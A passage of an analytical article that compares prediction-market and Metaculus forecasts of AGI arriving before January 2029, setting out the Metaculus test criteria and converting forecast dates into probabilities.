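Traders on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events, seem far more optimistic, but their contract pays out if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI, which is an easier condition to meet. In June 2026, *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the contract's listing on the crypto wallet Solflare, showed a 64% chance before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

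The company has to state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Calling a system "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" is not enough, so Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" probably wouldn't count. A false announcement could still count, because the rule depends on what the company announces.

Even if a company announced AGI in every case where RemNi's before-2029 market resolves yes, that would explain only 29 of the 64 percentage points in Kalshi's price. The two prices therefore imply at least a 35% chance that a company announces AGI before 2029 but RemNi's market resolves no. This figure is rough because the prices come from different people and are two months apart.

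The gap also appears within Manifold, so play money doesn't explain it. On 9 May 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI each a 14% chance of officially announcing AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind 12%. On the same day, RemNi's market put the chance of AGI itself before 2027 at 3%. The announcement market had only 11 traders, but its price for OpenAI was in line with prices on the large real-money sites. According to The Information, Kalshi and Polymarket had given OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026.

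An announcement is much easier to verify than general intelligence, so it suits an exchange that has to pay out real money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses whether Kalshi and Polymarket have the right questions. It suggests that important disagreements depend on questions such as "Will scaling get us all the way to AGI?", which a contract on announcements doesn't answer.

### Forecasts from late 2026

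The 29% price dates from April 2026, so it can't show whether that autumn's AI results changed traders' estimates. The results in mathematics may have changed them less than one would expect, since dreev's test is about remote work. Some well-known forecasters did become more confident.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's contributors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is harder than doing most remote jobs, yet even the low end is more than twice the 15% chance that Manifold traders gave in May to AGI arriving before 2028. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already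 speeding up research at one lab. Employers of ordinary remote workers might not notice such a speedup for some time.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The name suggests a lower bar than the AI Futures Project's. Both forecasts have a deadline a year before RemNi's, so each forecaster should give the same achievement at least as high a chance before 2029.

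There is some reason to take them seriously. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress. The least accurate were the public and superforecasters, even though superforecasters have strong records on other subjects. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders expected slightly too much, which is a reason to lower Legg's number a little.

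Todd's scorecard included company revenues and test results, but AI can exceed forecasts on both and still be unable to do an office job. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. That is a good reason to think 29% was too low, though it would be a stronger one if RemNi's market were about mathematics.

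## How the Metaculus questions differ and what they imply for January 2029

Metaculus asks when AGI will arrive, so you have to work out the chance that it arrives by 20 January 2029 from the spread of forecast dates. It also defines AGI by lists of tests, while RemNi describes it loosely. Metaculus's two main questions, one on "weakly general" AI and a harder one on "general" AI, had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters in July 2026, roughly seven times as many as had traded in Manifold's before-2029 market.

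### The two lists of tests

A user called Anthony opened the weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), in January of that year. Its original wording, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, asks for a single system that can do four things:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots. The silver medal was for typed conversation.
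- Score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The van couldn't pass the tractor because it was too slow", "it" is the van, but if you change "slow" to "wide", it becomes the tractor.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. The training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
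- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The question describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, although three quarters of students fall short of the required SAT score. A single "unified" system must be able to do all four, not a bundle of specialized programs. The system should, for instance, be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what is happening in the game while it plays.

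The general AI question opened in August 2020. It also demands a unified system, but the tests need only be possible for some humans:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The AI can use any suitable robot body.
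- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark that Hendrycks also worked on, counting only one attempt at each.

The exam requirement used to be stricter. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the question, still has the older text, which also requires at least 75% in every subject. By 15 March 2026, Metaculus had removed that clause from its own page, which is copied in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The clause had a weakness, because a perfect system would fail if the answer key for one subject contained enough mistakes. But removing it means that forecasts from before and after the change are for slightly different tests.

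Either question can resolve through a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developer. If people dispute whether a system counts as weak AGI, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. A similar panel can settle the general AI question. The resolution date is when somebody first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the judges recognize it only later, so a system that already exists could turn out to have been the first.

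### What current systems have passed

According to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*, the business professor Ethan Mollick counts three of the weak AGI question's four tests as met: GPT-3 passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test. Only the Atari game remains. The article warns that the evidence for each varies, and Mollick's count also combines three different models, while the question requires a single model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also separates one model's results from another's when it discusses OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalized and checked it, so the proof doesn't show what Astra can do alone.

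Newer models are better than GPT-4.5 at nearly everything, so one of them could presumably pass all three tests. But the SAT clause also restricts how a model is trained. Labs train their models on text from the internet, where SAT papers are easy to find, and seldom disclose exactly what they used. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail the clause because its training data included too many SAT exams. To pass the Turing test, somebody would have to build a version that behaves differently from commercial chatbots, which refuse certain requests and can therefore be identified by a judge who asks how to make a chemical weapon.

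The Atari game may no longer be much of an obstacle. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, and AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. A model that can do this can probably learn Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours, particularly since the rule's phrase "the equivalent of" real-time play might let a slow model pause the game to think. This is an inference from a different test, though, and AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

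Robotics is the main obstacle for the general AI question. No lab seems to have shown one system that can build a complicated model car and also pass the exams. The MMLU average is much closer to being met, since GPT-4o, a 2024 model, already scored 88.7%. APPS is harder to judge. GPT-4 scored only about 22%, and although AI has become far better at coding since then, labs now prefer to report results on newer, harder tests. A score of 90% may be impossible if enough APPS problems are faulty.

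Both questions were still open in late July 2026. A developer could try to resolve either one by stating that its model meets the criteria, but a lab gains little by announcing that its model has explored every room of a 1980s video game.

### From dates to a probability

By late July 2026 the median forecast for weak AGI was 3 September 2027, according to Metaculus. The quartiles were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, so forecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving before the earlier date and a 75% chance before the later one. Trump's term ends between the median and the later quartile, which puts the chance by then somewhere between 50% and 75%. To narrow this down, you can spread the 25 percentage points evenly over the days in between:

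1. The median and the later quartile are 790 days apart.
2. The term ends 505 days after the median.
3. 50 + 25 × 505/790 ≈ 66, so the chance of weak AGI by 20 January 2029 is about 66%.

For general AI the median was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The term ends 300 days into the 957 days between the earlier quartile and the median, so the sum is

25 + 25 × 300/957 ≈ 33

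or a chance of about 33%.

These figures are approximate. The probability per year is highest in the next few years and then falls, so a smooth curve would put perhaps one to three percentage points more before January 2029 than a straight line does.

The forecasts had also changed quickly. On 20 June 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 23 June 2028 for weak AGI and February 2033 for general AI. The same method gives weak AGI a 54% chance of arriving before the term ends. For general AI, the earlier quartile was 20 March 2029, two months after the end of the term, so the chance was slightly under 25%. In about five weeks, the estimate rose by roughly 12 percentage points for weak AGI and 8 for general AI.

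Before that jump, the weak AGI date had been moving later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020. But the Metaculus median was 2 May 2027 in July 2025 and 17 October 2027 by 30 October. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it moved almost 14 months later, while AI kept improving. Perhaps forecasters were becoming less sure that anybody would run the tests. Montezuma's Revenge and the rule about a unified system had already led one trader to bet Ṁ500 on NO in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market that stood at 29% in March 2025.

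### Metaculus beside Manifold

The general AI question is a better comparison for the before-2029 market, because the weak AGI tests require much less than RemNi's "any intellectual task". The table converts the Metaculus dates using the method above. The 20 days between the two deadlines make almost no difference.

| Date | General AI, earlier quartile | General AI, median | General AI by 20 January 2029 | Manifold, AGI before 2029 |
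|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | 33% | – |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | 41% | 57% |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | 26% | 26% |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – | – |
| 18 April 2026 | – | – | – | 29% |
| 20 June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | just under 25% | – |
| Late July 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | 33% | – |

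The last date with figures from both Manifold and Metaculus is 30 October 2025, when they were the same. The closest later figures are Manifold's 29% in April 2026 and Metaculus' just under 25% in June. The Metaculus median had barely moved since March, so it was probably around 25% in April too, a few points below Manifold's. Comparing Metaculus' 33% in July with Manifold's 29% in April would be misleading, because Metaculus moved sharply in between and Manifold may have too.

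In December 2024, two weeks before Bloomberg published Altman's remark, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* implied a 33% chance of general AI by January 2029. It implied the same chance in July 2026. The unchanged figure can still reflect new information, because the time left had fallen from 49 months to 30.

The table also helps explain why Manifold's price fell so far in 2025. RemNi's disappearance and the prospect of stricter moderators can't have affected Metaculus's general AI question, yet its odds of general AI by the end of the term roughly halved between the February forecast and the end of October. Manifold's odds fell by nearly three quarters. If news about AI caused a halving on both sites, something specific to Manifold caused the rest of its fall, quite possibly the change of judge. This division is rough, because the same news may affect the odds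 differently under the two definitions.

The gap in February 2025, 57% against 41%, is what you would expect from the rules, because RemNi's market didn't require a robot and an AI could match people at every intellectual task before it could assemble a model car. It is harder to explain why the gap then disappeared. A stricter judge on Manifold could have offset the robot requirement on Metaculus, but there is no reason the two should add exactly the same difficulty. Many people on both sites may be forecasting their own idea of AGI without thinking much about each question's rules. In that case, the agreement is much better evidence of what people expect of AGI in general than of how either question will resolve.

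Although both figures are 26%, the forecasters may expect different events. The chance that at least one question resolves yes by January 2029 could range from 26%, if the two always resolved yes together, to 52%, if they never did. It is probably nearer 26%, since an AI good enough for one definition is more likely to meet the other.

### The same question on Manifold

Manifold's copy of the general AI question uses mostly the same test as the Metaculus original, but it had only 23 traders in April 2026. It then showed an expected year of 2036.38, or about May 2036, which looks nearly four years later than Metaculus' median of September 2032 from the month before.

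An expected year is an average, so a few very late dates can raise it without moving the median. If the arrival dates 2029, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2080 were equally likely, the median would be 2032 and the average 2042. AGI forecasts have a similar long tail of late dates because AGI can't arrive much earlier than now but could take a century.

The Manifold traders may even have expected AGI sooner than the Metaculus forecasters, who in June 2026 put a quarter of the probability after June 2041. If each of the three earlier quarters is represented by its midpoint, the average Metaculus date is later than Manifold's as long as the last quarter averages later than about 2050. It very likely does, since in February 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1.7% chance to dates after 2199. Part of the difference is an artifact of the Manifold market's scale, which stops at 2100.

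### Do the tests measure AGI?

A common complaint about the Metaculus questions is that none of the tests resembles a job. An AI could pass them all and still be unable to hold an office job. It is just as possible that an AI could replace most office workers and not count as AGI because it couldn't handle small plastic parts.

Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* bet on whether it will seem absurd to call the winning system AGI. The creator's rough standard is whether the system has a fundamental limitation that would stop it from, for example, running a company or developing new medications. In April 2026 the price was 76%, but only seven people had traded, for a total of Ṁ77, so it reflects very few opinions.

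Metaculus' own forecasts give better grounds for suspicion. In July 2026, the median forecast among 357 Metaculus forecasters was that the first superintelligent AI would arrive about 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and the groups of forecasters differ. But taken at face value, the forecasts imply that superintelligence will arrive before an AI that can pass four tests some humans can already pass. Either the forecasters on one question are ignoring those on the other, or they think the general AI tests will lag well behind the technology.

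Fixed tests are defensible because people can check them. If a robot builds the car on camera and a lab publishes the scores, there is little left to argue about, whereas someone betting in the before-2029 market has to guess how dreev and the moderators will judge the question. AGI Society says "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", so any list of tests will leave something out, but forecasters can at least see what is missing.

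This argument supports having tests more strongly than it supports these particular tests. Both questions require a system to pass everything, so a single odd item, such as an Atari game, can delay the answer for years. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage avoid this problem in a test that AGI Society includes in its comparison. They set ten very different tasks and would accept eight successes as strong evidence of generality.

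The Metaculus criteria can also change, and they depend partly on judgment. The exam clause changed while the question was open, Metaculus staff decide whether a Turing test was well designed, and a panel of three can settle the general AI question without any demonstration. Metaculus forecasters therefore have to guess how judges will rule, though they have more guidance than Manifold's traders do.

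Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, makes a similar complaint about resolution criteria on both prediction markets and Metaculus. He sees a solution in AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. You could give one your own definition of AGI and ask for the chance that it arrives by 20 January 2029, instead of looking for a market that uses the same definition. But Alexander says researchers still have to learn how well AI forecasters do on less traditional questions, and there is no track record for the arrival of AGI to judge them by.
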